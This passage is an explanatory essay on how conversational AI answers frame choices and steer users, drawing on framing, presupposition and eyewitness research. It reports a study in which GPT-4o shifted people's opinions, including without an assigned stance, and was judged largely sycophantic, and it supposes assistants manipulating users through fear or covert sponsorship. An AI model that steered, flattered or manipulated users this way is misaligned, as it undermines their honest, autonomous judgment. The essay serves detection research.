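# Detecting framing and steering in the answers of conversational AI systems

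## What framing is, and how an AI answer carries assumptions

Framing is the selection, order and wording that make some considerations or assumptions in a text more prominent than others. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1980s in experiments on choice, and communication scholars have studied it in news reports and political debate. It also matters in the answers of conversational AI systems, because people ask them for advice as well as facts. An answer can influence a reader's judgment without making an argument, through the facts it puts first and the assumptions it leaves unstated. Checking the answer for errors will not reveal this influence, since every sentence may be true.

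### One question, two answers

Suppose that a user asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city. The pay is 15% higher than in the present job, rent is 10% higher, and the user's partner would have to find new work. One possible answer runs as follows:

> The new job pays 15% more, and it is the natural next step in your career. Rent is 10% higher, which will take up part of the raise, and your partner will need to find new work. Ask early on how the company decides on promotions, so that you get the most out of the move.

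Here is another:

> Your partner would have to find new work, and your rent would go up by 10%. The 15% raise would soften the blow. Before you give up the stability you have now, work out whether the two of you could live on one salary for a few months.

A fact-checker would pass both. They differ in everything else:

| | Growth answer | Stability answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Pay up 15%, rent up 10%, partner must find new work | The same three |
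| Stress | The raise comes first, and the advice concerns promotion | The partner's job comes first, and the advice concerns running short of money |
| Omissions | How long the partner might go without an income | What the job could lead to in later years |
| Assumptions | The user's career has a natural next step, and advancing is the goal | The move is a blow, the user has stability now, and keeping it is the goal |

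The user never said which goal mattered more, but each answer chooses one, partly through presuppositions. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted instead of stating. For example, "when you stop wasting time" presupposes that you waste time. One test is to negate the sentence and see which assumptions remain. "The raise would not soften the blow" still presupposes a blow, so a user who disputes the point about money may still accept that the move is a misfortune. Linguists call it "accommodation" when a listener accepts background that has not been established. Other assumptions have no trigger word. The growth answer never states that a career matters more than a settled household, and a reader can infer this only from the order of the facts and the kind of advice that follows them.

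### The same facts in other words

A framing effect is a difference in people's judgments or choices that the frame causes while the underlying facts stay the same. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it.

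One group of 152 students read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose A and 28% chose B. A second group of 155 read the same story, but with the same two programs described by how many people would die. Under Program C, which is equivalent to A, "400 people will die". Under Program D, which is equivalent to B, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

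Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in logically equivalent ways, such as 90% survival and 10% mortality. Its effect on preferences is especially important in the study of choice because it breaks a rule most people would accept on reflection, that a preference should depend on the options and not on how someone describes them.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people is therefore worth more than one third of the value of saving 600, so the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. Likewise, 400 certain deaths look worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing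 effects*, cites a later version of the theory, in which the value of a gain is *x* raised to the power 0.88. With that exponent, saving 600 people is worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth some 12% less than saving 200 for certain. For losses, the gamble is about 5% less bad than the certain deaths. These calculations leave aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities. The theory explains the direction of the shift but not why roughly a quarter of each group chose the other way, and Kühberger criticizes it for lacking an error model that could explain those choices.

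Later studies have repeatedly found the effect, though it is often smaller. Kühberger reports a standardised effect of 0.60 (the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome) from a large replication project that pooled results from many laboratories. A meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with problems of the same type found that 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. This gap of 22 percentage points is less than half the 50-point gap found in 1981.

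Researchers disagree about whether the two versions are equivalent. Program A mentions the 200 survivors and leaves the reader to work out the 400 deaths. In a 2001 experiment by the political scientist James Druckman, which Kühberger describes, the sure option included both numbers, and the framing effect disappeared. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, covers 81 variants of such problems with samples of 906 and 521 people. It found that differences in how fully the options are described cause part of the effect. So even in the textbook case of equivalence framing, some of the effect comes from leaving out a number. An assistant that gives both numbers probably removes much of the imbalance.

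The same trick works with the job offer. "Moving would raise your pay by 15% and your rent by 10%" is arithmetically the same as "Staying would mean about 13% less pay and 9% less rent than moving". The second wording makes the other city the baseline, so the raise becomes something the user loses by staying.

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) argued that the literature on this kind of framing looked contradictory because researchers were using one word for several procedures, and it proposed a typology that is still widely used. Risky choice framing, as in the disease problem, changes people's willingness to take a risk. Attribute framing describes one characteristic of a thing in positive or negative terms and changes how people evaluate it. *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth) reports an experiment in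 which consumers rated ground beef more favourably under the label "75% lean" than under "25% fat", though the gap shrank once they had tasted the meat. Goal framing presents the consequences of an act and can affect how persuasive a message is. For example, a writer can stress what the user gains by accepting an offer or what the user forgoes by declining it. The evidence for goal framing is poor. Kühberger puts the effects at around 0.10 in the earlier meta-analyses and finds no consistent pattern in the recent ones. A finding about one type of framing is therefore weak evidence about another, and the claim that "framing works" is too vague to test on an AI system.

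### Stressing one true thing over another

The two answers about the job contain the same three facts, but one adds a point about promotion and the other a point about living on one salary, so they are not logically equivalent. This is emphasis framing, which means stressing one true consideration over another. Kühberger gives an example from Druckman in which a speaker can present government assistance to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a problem of public spending, and neither description implies the other.

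The standard definition of this kind of framing comes from the study of communication. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a certain view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news about other countries. In that frame, civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the moral judgment was that the rebels were atheistic aggressors, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four parts. The stability answer defines a problem (a household at risk) and suggests a remedy (work out first whether one salary would be enough), but it contains no moral judgment.

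Salience is how readily a consideration comes to mind when a person makes a judgment. According to Entman, a writer can make a point more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it, or tying it to a familiar symbol. What the writer leaves out matters as much. In survey research that Entman cites, respondents relied mostly on the considerations mentioned in the question. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question mentioned civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it mentioned public health.

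Two texts can also disagree sharply within the same frame. Entman describes how American news reports before the Gulf War presented a choice between going to war now and imposing sanctions now, with war likely later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The two job answers similarly treat the offer as something to take or leave, and neither suggests asking the employer for a later start or remote work. Someone who compared only these two answers would see that they disagree about growth and stability but miss the assumption they share.

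Emphasis framing is harder to judge than equivalence framing. If people choose differently when the same outcome is described as "200 saved" rather than "400 die", they are making a mistake, whichever choice is right. But if they choose differently after reading about promotion than after reading about a partner's lost income, they may simply be responding to different reasons. The concept can also become too broad to be useful. Druckman (2001) observed that the terms "frame" and "framing" usually lack a precise and consistent definition, and Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar warned against a definition so broad that it covers virtually every persuasive effect. They urged researchers to drop the general label and say which kind of framing they mean. That is good advice for work on AI answers, where most of the interesting cases involve emphasis.

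### Why finding a frame is not finding steering

It is hard to see how an assistant could avoid this by answering neutrally. An answer has to begin and end somewhere, and it cannot contain every consideration that bears on a move to another city. Even a bare list of the three facts would set one gain against two drawbacks. There isn't always a neutral word, either. Tversky and Kahneman recount how the credit-card industry asked that any price difference between cash and card purchases be called a "cash discount" and not a "credit-card surcharge". Either label implies a normal price, the higher one for a discount and the lower one for a surcharge, and consumers give up a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge.

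Including facts from the other side does not remove a frame either. Entman argued that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a few contrary facts scattered through a story do not challenge how the story defines the problem. The growth answer mentions the higher rent and the partner's job but still frames the decision in terms of growth.

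Every answer has some frame, so the presence of one is little evidence of steering. Steering is a systematic effect of a system's answers that moves users' judgments or choices in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. If an assistant gave the growth answer to a random half of its users and the stability answer to the other half, it might sway many of them without shifting the group as a whole in either direction. If it gave the growth answer to nine in ten users who had expressed no preference, and those users then accepted such job offers more often than they otherwise would have, that would be steering.

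The phrase "than they otherwise would have" requires a baseline, which is the text or condition a researcher compares an answer with before calling it slanted. The baseline might be the user's own account of the situation, a careers adviser's reply, or an answer that gives both goals equal space, and the choice can affect whether the answer counts as slanted.

### What a detector has to show

Anyone who claims that an assistant steers its users by framing has three things to establish:

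1. that the answers contain a particular frame;
2. where that frame comes from;
3. that it changes what people think or choose.

Evidence for a frame has to come from features of the text that another reader could check, such as the order of the facts, the presuppositions and the omissions, and from enough answers to rule out chance. Counting favourable and unfavourable words is inadequate, and Entman criticised media researchers for doing so because such counts treat every term as equally salient.

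The source of a frame matters because the assistant may only be repeating the user's own. A user who writes "I feel stuck here" has largely asked for the growth answer. If the user's message was neutral, the frame may come from the model or from instructions added by the company running the product. Entman locates frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the culture. The idea that a career should advance is common enough in the culture that a model could have learned it from almost any body of writing about work.

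Analysing a text cannot show how it affects people, which requires separate evidence. Entman describes salience as a product of the interaction of texts and receivers. Readers may overlook a point the writer stressed, or notice an obscure one because it fits what they already believe. They also cannot reliably report how a frame affected them, since Tversky and Kahneman found that people facing a decision are normally unaware of the other ways it could have been framed. Even when framing changes people's opinions, it need not change their behaviour. In a meta-analysis of framing in messages about food, reported by Kühberger, positive wording had a standardised effect of 0.82 on attitudes and 0.05 on intentions.

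## How an unstated assumption changes a reader's judgment

Suppose the user with the job offer gets the stability answer and follows its advice. Before giving up "the stability you have now", the user works out whether two people could live on one salary for a few months. That calculation relies on an assumption that nobody stated or defended, which is that the user's life is stable now and moving would end that stability. The current employer might be about to lay people off, so staying could be risky too. The user could have thought of this, but is busy with the calculation the answer prompted.

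A frame can also affect judgment by bringing some considerations to mind before others, or by giving a hint of what the writer thinks. The difference matters because a reader who takes the hint may not be making a mistake.

### How an assumption enters a conversation

Philosophers of language call the background to a conversation its common ground. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines this as whatever all the participants accept for the purpose of the conversation, believe that the others accept, believe that the others believe this, and so on. A speaker who presupposes something treats it as part of the common ground. Usually it already is, but a speaker can also add something new by presupposing it.

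In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because "I have to pick up my sister at the airport". Bob did not know that she had a sister, but he can see that Alice is treating the sister as shared background. He assumes that people know whether they have sisters, and he has no reason to think she is lying, so he comes to believe that she has one. Both of them can then take the sister for granted. Bob may still reject the excuse by replying that the sister can take a bus, but that reply accepts the assumption that Alice has a sister.

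Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named accommodation and stated a rule for it. If someone says something that requires a presupposition not already in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. The "score" of a conversation therefore tends to change so that whatever people say counts as acceptable. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules, and the count does not change to make him right. Accommodation is why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd. Listeners have already assumed that Fred has children by the time they hear the second half.

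Under Lewis's rule, a presupposition comes into existence "provided that nobody objects". He noted that people may try to exploit the rule, as when two debaters each try to get the other to take parts of their case for granted. A user can object to an assistant's assumption in their next message, but only if they notice it.

Stalnaker's account suggests that users are more likely to accept an assumption when they think the assistant knows more about the subject than they do. Bob believes that Alice has a sister because Alice would know. The user knows much better than the assistant whether their present job is secure, so they are in a good position to reject "the stability you have now". They may be less sure how careers in the field usually develop, and more willing to defer to an assistant that calls the offer "the natural next step".

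People can also accept something for the purpose of a conversation without believing it. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice looks at Bob's baby daughter and asks "how old is he?" Bob can correct her, or let the mistake pass and give the baby's age. Likewise, a user who goes along with an assistant's assumption for a few messages does not necessarily believe it.

### Denying the sentence to find the assumption

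The negation test works because presuppositions, unlike the ordinary consequences of a sentence, usually remain when a speaker denies the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it after "if". Linguists call this projection. The table applies the test to sentences from the two job answers, reworded slightly so that each can be denied.

| Sentence | Denial | What the denial removes | What remains |
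|---|---|---|---|
| This job is the natural next step in your career. | This job is not the natural next step in your career. | That this job is the step | That your career has a natural next step |
| You should do the sums before you give up the stability you have now. | You need not do the sums before you give up the stability you have now. | That you should do the sums | That you have stability now |
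| The new job pays 15% more. | The new job does not pay 15% more. | The size of the raise | That there is a new job |

The assumption in the last row is harmless because the user supplied it, but the assistant introduced the other two. A user who answers "No, this isn't the natural next step for me" disagrees with the growth answer but still accepts that a career has such steps. To reject the assumption, the user would have to bring it up separately, perhaps by saying that twenty more years in the present role would be fine.

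Definite phrases such as "the natural next step" are a common trigger for unstated assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) also lists verbs such as "know", verbs of change such as "stop" and "continue", and clauses that begin with "before" or "after". It describes this list as only a small sample.

Testing for a presupposition by negating the sentence can mislead, so the encyclopedia recommends trying several constructions. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, which looks like a presupposition, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not suggest this. Searching for trigger words is no more reliable. The verb "know" normally presupposes that what follows is true, yet an American general who said "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive" was not assuming that Omar was alive. A program that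 counted every "know" in an assistant's answers as a presupposition would misclassify such sentences.

A listener's conclusion also depends on what the speaker could know. Stalnaker imagines a grandson who says he may someday bore his grandchildren with stories like the ones his grandfather tells him. A listener would not infer that he has grandchildren or ever will. The test also misses assumptions that have no trigger word, such as the growth answer's ranking of career above household.

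### A barn that was not there

The classic evidence that people absorb presuppositions without checking them comes from research on eyewitnesses. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes a study by Loftus and Zanni in which 100 students watched a short film of a multiple-car accident and then answered 22 questions. Six were test questions, three about things that were in the film and three about things that were not. Half of the students read these in the form "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" The word "the" presupposes that there was a broken headlight. Students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the item, whether or not it was in the film.

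This effect appeared in students' answers to the same question that contained the presupposition, so some may just have guessed what the questioner expected. Loftus's later experiments put a week between the presupposition and the test question. In one of them, 150 students watched a videotape of an accident and answered ten questions about it. Half were asked how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn on the country road. The other half were asked the same question with no mention of a barn. The film showed no barn. A week later, all of them were asked, "Did you see a barn?" Of the 75 students who had read about the barn, 13 (17.3%) said yes, compared with 2 of the other 75 (2.7%). The false presupposition had a clear effect, although most of the students who read it did not report a barn.

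Perhaps the word "barn" alone was enough, and the students had only a vague memory of something about a barn. Loftus tested this with another 150 students and a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that presupposed the same things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A control group of 50 answered neither kind. To hide their purpose, Loftus placed the five key questions among 40 others. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions:

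| Earlier questions | "Yes" to things not in the film |
|---|---|
| Presupposed the thing | 29.2% |
| Asked about the thing | 15.6% |
| Did not mention the thing | 8.4% |

The difference between presupposing something and asking about it was statistically significant, but the difference between asking about it and not mentioning it was not, so merely mentioning it does not explain the result.

A false number presupposed in a question can also shift people's estimates even when they don't repeat it. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Loftus then asked half of them about "the four demonstrators" and the other half about "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the students asked about four remembered 6.40 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.85. Only 10% of each group gave the exact number from the earlier question, and the difference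 remained when Loftus left those students out. She concluded that people add the new information to their memory of the event and later answer from the altered memory.

These students were recalling a film they had watched for a few minutes at most, whereas someone deciding about a job is judging their own life. Loftus mentions a small unpublished study that is closer to the second case. Forty people who believed they were taking part in market research were asked how often they had headaches. Those who read "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 a week. Those who read "occasionally" instead of "frequently" reported an average of 0.7. The wording affected their answers even though they knew far more about their own headaches than the interviewer did. But it may have changed what they counted as a headache rather than how many they believed they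 had had.

### What comes to mind first

A reader can reject every doubtful assumption in an answer and still be influenced by its emphasis. People usually judge from what comes to mind rather than from everything they know, and a consideration that comes to mind early tends to count for more. One can model a judgment as a weighted sum of considerations, in which the frame changes the weights but not the facts.

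Leong (2017) describes a version of this explanation called query theory. Someone judging ground beef labelled "75% lean" first searches memory for reasons to like it and then for reasons not to. Because the favourable search comes first, it turns up more, which would explain why people rate this beef higher than beef labelled "25% fat". Similarly, a user who reads about the raise first and promotion last may think of several good things about the new job before considering the partner's career. A user who reads the stability answer starts with the partner and may think of several dangers before considering the raise.

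Salience also affects the meaning of words. In Lewis's example, "the cat" at first means Bruce, who is dashing about the room. After several sentences about Albert, a cat who lives in New Zealand, it means Albert. Similarly, after a paragraph about the partner's lost income, "the risk" will mean the risk of moving. A user who then asks "How can I reduce the risk?" has left out the risk of staying.

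A user can correct a false presupposition once somebody points it out. Emphasis is harder to correct this way, because the user may agree with every sentence in the answer. The user would need to learn what consideration the answer left out.

### What a choice of words reveals

Query theory treats the response to "75% lean" as a bias, because the order of a person's thoughts has nothing to do with the quality of the meat. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, offered a more charitable explanation. A speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions can itself be informative. Calling beef "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than that, and calling it "25% fat" suggests that beef is usually less fatty. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, calls this reference point information. The listener learns what the speaker is comparing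 the beef with, and it is sensible to take that into account.

The same is true of advice. If a friend who has worked in the industry for years calls the offer "the natural next step", she reveals that she thinks people in the user's position normally accept such offers. If she talks about what the user would "give up" by leaving, she probably thinks staying is normal. Because she knows the industry, either hint gives the user some evidence of what people normally do.

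If framing works by inference, people who are good at inferring a writer's beliefs should be more affected by it, and a recent set of experiments suggests that they are. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which states that the two groups are equal but makes boys the standard of comparison. In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report on boys' and girls' equal achievement in mathematics. The sentences made boys the standard for half of the participants and girls for the other half. Participants then had to say which sex was naturally more skilled. They also took a test, using two invented peoples, of how well they could infer a writer's beliefs from this kind of word order.

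Participants who chose the standard group as more skilled had scored 80% on average on the inference test, while the rest had scored 70%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference was modest (a standardised effect of 0.35), but it appeared again in the second experiment and held when the researchers controlled for reflective thinking and the ability to read other people's states of mind. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that framing only affects careless readers. It is a correlation, though, because researchers cannot randomly assign inference ability. Participants also could not answer "neither", although the results were similar when the researchers accounted for participants' confidence.

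Readers who notice a hint can also decide to ignore it. Holmes and colleagues asked participants which part of the report had influenced them most. Among the 29% who did not mention the sentences about equality, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the children were from Montana and Wyoming, about whom people have no stereotype in mathematics. Holmes and colleagues take this to mean that some people noticed the implied stereotype and discounted it, but they call the evidence indirect.

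One of their comparisons also shows why a baseline matters. Among participants who read no report, 73% thought that children from Alberta were better at mathematics than children from Manitoba. The figure was 58% after a report that made Albertans the standard and 45% after one that made Manitobans the standard, a difference of 13 percentage points. Even with the wording that favoured Alberta, the figure was below the 73% baseline, presumably because both reports said that the groups were equal.

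### When a framing effect is an error

Researchers commonly take framing effects as evidence that human decisions are incoherent, as the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* explains. Sher and McKenzie argue that this conclusion follows only if the logically equivalent descriptions are also equivalent in information, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" may be logically equivalent without meeting this condition. If a reader takes the first as a sign that an expert thinks well of the programme, the two groups in the disease problem received different information, and their different choices need not be inconsistent.

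This weakens the charge of irrationality, but it does not show that readers reach the right answer. In an experiment, the researcher usually assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the programmes. Readers who draw a conclusion from it are relying on a habit that works well in ordinary conversation but fails here. The argument also does not rule out salience, which may be operating at the same time. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling readers that a coin toss had decided the wording. Readers who believed this would have no hint to respond to, but the raise would still come to mind first.

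How much a reader can infer from a speaker's wording therefore depends largely on whether it reflects knowledge of the case. The friend's remark about the next step reflects such knowledge. But if an assistant would use the same phrase for almost any offer with a raise, the user learns little from it about this one. A user who takes the phrase as an opinion about the offer has made a reasonable inference but been misled. So a system that produces a misleading frame is at fault even if readers respond sensibly to frames.

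### Whether readers check presuppositions less than statements

Many linguists believe that an assumption is more likely to go unchallenged when a speaker presupposes it than when the speaker asserts it. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025) explain why in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, with an argument they partly attribute to Lombardi Vallauri. A speaker who presents something as already known signals that the listener need not process it carefully, so the listener is less likely to ask whether it is true. Someone who does question it has to interrupt the conversation to argue about the background, which can seem uncooperative. On this view, a listener is more likely to question whether their career has a natural next step after hearing "Your career has a natural next step, and this is it" than after hearing "This is the natural next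 step in your career", which presupposes that there is one.

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites two works from 2023, by Thoma and colleagues and by Moldovan, for the claim that presuppositions often persuade better than direct assertions. It also cites behavioural experiments, going back to Erickson and Mattson in 1981, as evidence that people process presuppositions faster and less deeply. Loftus's results do not settle whether presuppositions mislead more than assertions, because she compared presupposing a school bus with asking about one. None of her groups read a plain statement that there had been a school bus, which might have misled more or fewer people than the presupposition did.

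According to Garassino and colleagues, experiments suggest that verbs of change such as "start" and "stop" require more mental work than definite phrases such as "the stability you have now", because the reader has to reconstruct an earlier situation that the text does not describe. Garassino and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4 used verbs of change more often than politicians did in political speeches, while the politicians relied more on definite phrases. Readers may put all the extra work into understanding the assumption and none into checking it, but the experiments still count against the idea that readers process every presupposition shallowly. There is good evidence that people often accept presuppositions unchecked, but it is less certain that they would have checked the same content more carefully if it had been stated directly.

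The advantage disappears when the assumption is surprising. In an example Stalnaker borrows from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week". If this is how the father learns of the engagement, he is unlikely to accept the word "fiancé" without comment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that a speaker can present new information as given only if it is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. Sieker and colleagues similarly note that a listener who does not know what animals the speaker owns will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin.

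Users are therefore most likely to accept assumptions that sound ordinary. A user would probably object to "when you stop wasting your talent" but probably not to "the natural next step in your career", although the assistant may have no better grounds for the second phrase than for the first.

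## How framing differs from persuasion, bias, sycophancy and manipulation

A user who meant to turn down a job reads an answer that emphasizes growth and decides to take it. The decision alone does not show how the answer changed the user's mind. The user may now give more weight to career, which would be framing in the strict sense, or may have come to believe that their partner would find work quickly, which would be persuasion. A friend who wanted to undo the influence would need to know which had happened, because facts about the local job market can correct a mistaken belief about the partner's prospects but cannot show that the user is giving career too much weight.

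### Weights and values

The weighted sum of considerations can be written as a formula for a person's attitude, *A*. Each consideration has a value *v*, which is how good or bad the person thinks it is, and a weight *w*, which is how much it counts in the judgment:

*A* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

*Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, 1997) distinguished framing from traditional theories of persuasion, which focus on changes in belief. In the model, a persuasive message changes the values, usually by changing what people believe, while a frame changes the weights and can do so without telling people anything new.

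Suppose the user rates two considerations, the career opportunity at +2 and the disruption to the partner's life at −3. If the two count equally, each has a weight of 0.5 and the attitude is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the user leans slightly against moving.

The growth answer might raise the weight of career to 0.7 and leave 0.3 for the disruption. The attitude is then 1.4 − 0.9 = +0.5, so the user leans towards moving, although their ratings of the job and the disruption have not changed. Or the answer might leave the weights unchanged and convince the user that the disruption would be mild, with a value of −1 instead of −3. The attitude is then 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The answer could also mention something the user had not considered, perhaps that the new city has many employers in the partner's field. If the user rates this at +2.5 and gives all three considerations equal weight, the attitude is again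 +0.5.

| | Career | Partner's disruption | Employers in the partner's field | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.5 × 2 | 0.5 × −3 | not considered | −0.5 |
| Changed weights | 0.7 × 2 | 0.3 × −3 | not considered | +0.5 |
| Changed value | 0.5 × 2 | 0.5 × −1 | not considered | +0.5 |
| New consideration | ⅓ × 2 | ⅓ × −3 | ⅓ × 2.5 | +0.5 |

A researcher who asked only how the user felt about moving would record a one-point rise in every case, and so could not distinguish framing from persuasion. To do that, the researcher would also have to ask how good or bad the user finds each consideration and how much each one matters to the decision.

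The model also predicts that framing has the most effect on people who are torn. Moving 0.2 of the weight from one consideration to another changes the attitude by 0.2 times the difference between the two considerations' values. For this user the difference is 5, so the attitude changes by 1 point. For a user whose partner would quite like to move, and who rates that at +1, the difference is only 1, so the attitude changes by 0.2. People who are torn are probably also the most likely to ask an assistant for advice.

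In real judgments, weight and value are not always separate. A user who spends ten minutes thinking about promotion may start to expect more from it, so that a change in weight leads to a change in value. People may also misjudge their own weights. The model is still useful because it identifies what a study must measure before anyone can attribute a change of mind to a frame.

### Whether emphasis works by adding information

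News stories appear to change both the weight readers give to their beliefs and the content of those beliefs. *News framing and public opinion* (2012) reports an experiment with 1,537 people that found evidence that news frames affect opinions in both ways, more prominently by changing the content of beliefs. In the terms of the model, much of what communication scholars had called framing was persuasion. However, researchers can randomly assign which story people read but not whose beliefs change, so other differences between readers may explain part of the link between beliefs and opinions.

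The political scientists Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus object more generally that many studies of emphasis framing also give participants new information, and so cannot show that emphasis caused the effects. The growth answer has this problem. Its advice to ask "how the company decides on promotions" suggests that the company promotes people from within. A user who did not know this learns a reason to accept, which is missing from the stability answer. If users who read the growth answer accept more often, this new reason could explain the whole difference.

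A defender of framing research can reply that most political frames appeal to considerations people already have. People already believe that free speech is valuable and violence is bad, so a news story that stresses one of these mostly reminds them of it. The 2012 experiment partly supports this reply, since importance was one of its two routes. Researchers can also remove the problem by giving both groups all the facts and varying only the order and emphasis. They can also check decisions the answer did not mention. If the growth answer made the user give more weight to career in general, the user should also become keener on an evening course that could lead to promotion, but not if the answer only taught them something about this company.

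The objection limits what older studies can show, but selective information can still do harm. An assistant that tells a user about promotions and says nothing about the partner's prospects has influenced the decision, whether or not a psychologist would call it framing. To detect this, an evaluator needs a list of the relevant facts and a record of which ones each answer included. Finding out whether emphasis alone would have had the same effect requires an experiment that keeps the facts the same.

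### Bias, sycophancy and manipulation

Framing and persuasion describe how an answer changes one person's judgment, while bias, as used here, is a pattern across many outputs. Steering requires an effect on users, but bias does not. An assistant that gave the growth answer to nearly all users who stated no preference would be biased towards growth even if they all ignored the advice.

A sycophantic assistant slants its answers toward what each user wants, encouraging the user who wants to leave and reassuring the user who wants to stay. If equal numbers of users want each, a researcher who pooled the answers would find no bias, even though every answer was slanted. Researchers therefore test for sycophancy by comparing answers to prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion.

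Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it. An assistant that told the user "you will be the last of your friends still stuck here" would be exploiting a fear of falling behind, which has little to do with whether the job is good. An assistant also manipulates the user if it promotes a sponsor's product while appearing to give neutral advice.

Each term calls for a different test:

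| Term | What it concerns | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | How much each consideration counts | Give two groups the same facts with different emphasis, and compare how important they say each consideration is |
| Persuasion | What the person believes and values | Ask people to rate each consideration before and after the answer |
| Bias | A lean across many outputs | Collect answers to many neutral requests, and compare them with a baseline |
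| Sycophancy | Whether the answer follows the user's view | Send matched prompts, one from a user who wants to go and one from a user who wants to stay |
| Manipulation | Whether the influence bypasses or exploits reasoning | Explain to people how the answer influenced them, and see whether they take back their change of mind |

The terms can overlap. If a user writes "I feel stuck here" and gets the growth answer, the answer may be both framed and sycophantic. If most users who write to the assistant about work feel stuck, its answers as a whole will lean towards growth, and only the matched prompts will show that the lean came from the users.

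*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate sycophancy from persuasion in conversation. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked aloud for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, to maintain that it had not gone far enough, or to take no stance, but they never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

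People's opinions moved towards whichever stance the model was assigned, and they moved further when that stance was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned stance. This is consistent with the model's own leanings steering people in ordinary conversation, without anyone instructing it to. A model with no assigned stance is therefore a questionable baseline, because treating those conversations as neutral would underestimate the effect of the pro-feminist stance and overestimate the effect of the other stance.

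Frantzi and colleagues judged nearly all the conversations sycophantic, meaning that the model reinforced the user's opinion or softened its disagreement so much that it did not really challenge the user. They found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, although sycophancy did affect how people experienced the conversation. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions, because the researchers did not assign it at random and had few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. The finding does make it less likely that the model's agreeableness explains the shifts in opinion. It also suggests that a pleasant conversation is a poor sign that a user's views were unaffected.

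Manipulation is the hardest of these to test for, because a framing effect does not by itself show that anything has bypassed a person's reasoning. Druckman argued that people mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. The disclosure test in the table is meant to distinguish such use from manipulation. If a user learns that the answer stressed promotion because a recruitment firm had paid for it, and then changes their mind back, they probably would not have endorsed the influence at the time. But the test can err in both directions, because some users will reverse a sound decision out of annoyance, and others will stay afraid even after learning that somebody set out to frighten them.

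### What makes AI systems persuasive

Most experiments on AI influence have measured persuasion in a broad sense: researchers tell a model which position to promote and record how far people's attitudes move. These studies therefore do not measure how much an assistant steers people when nobody has told it to. They do show which features of an answer influence readers most, and factual claims had more influence than psychological techniques.

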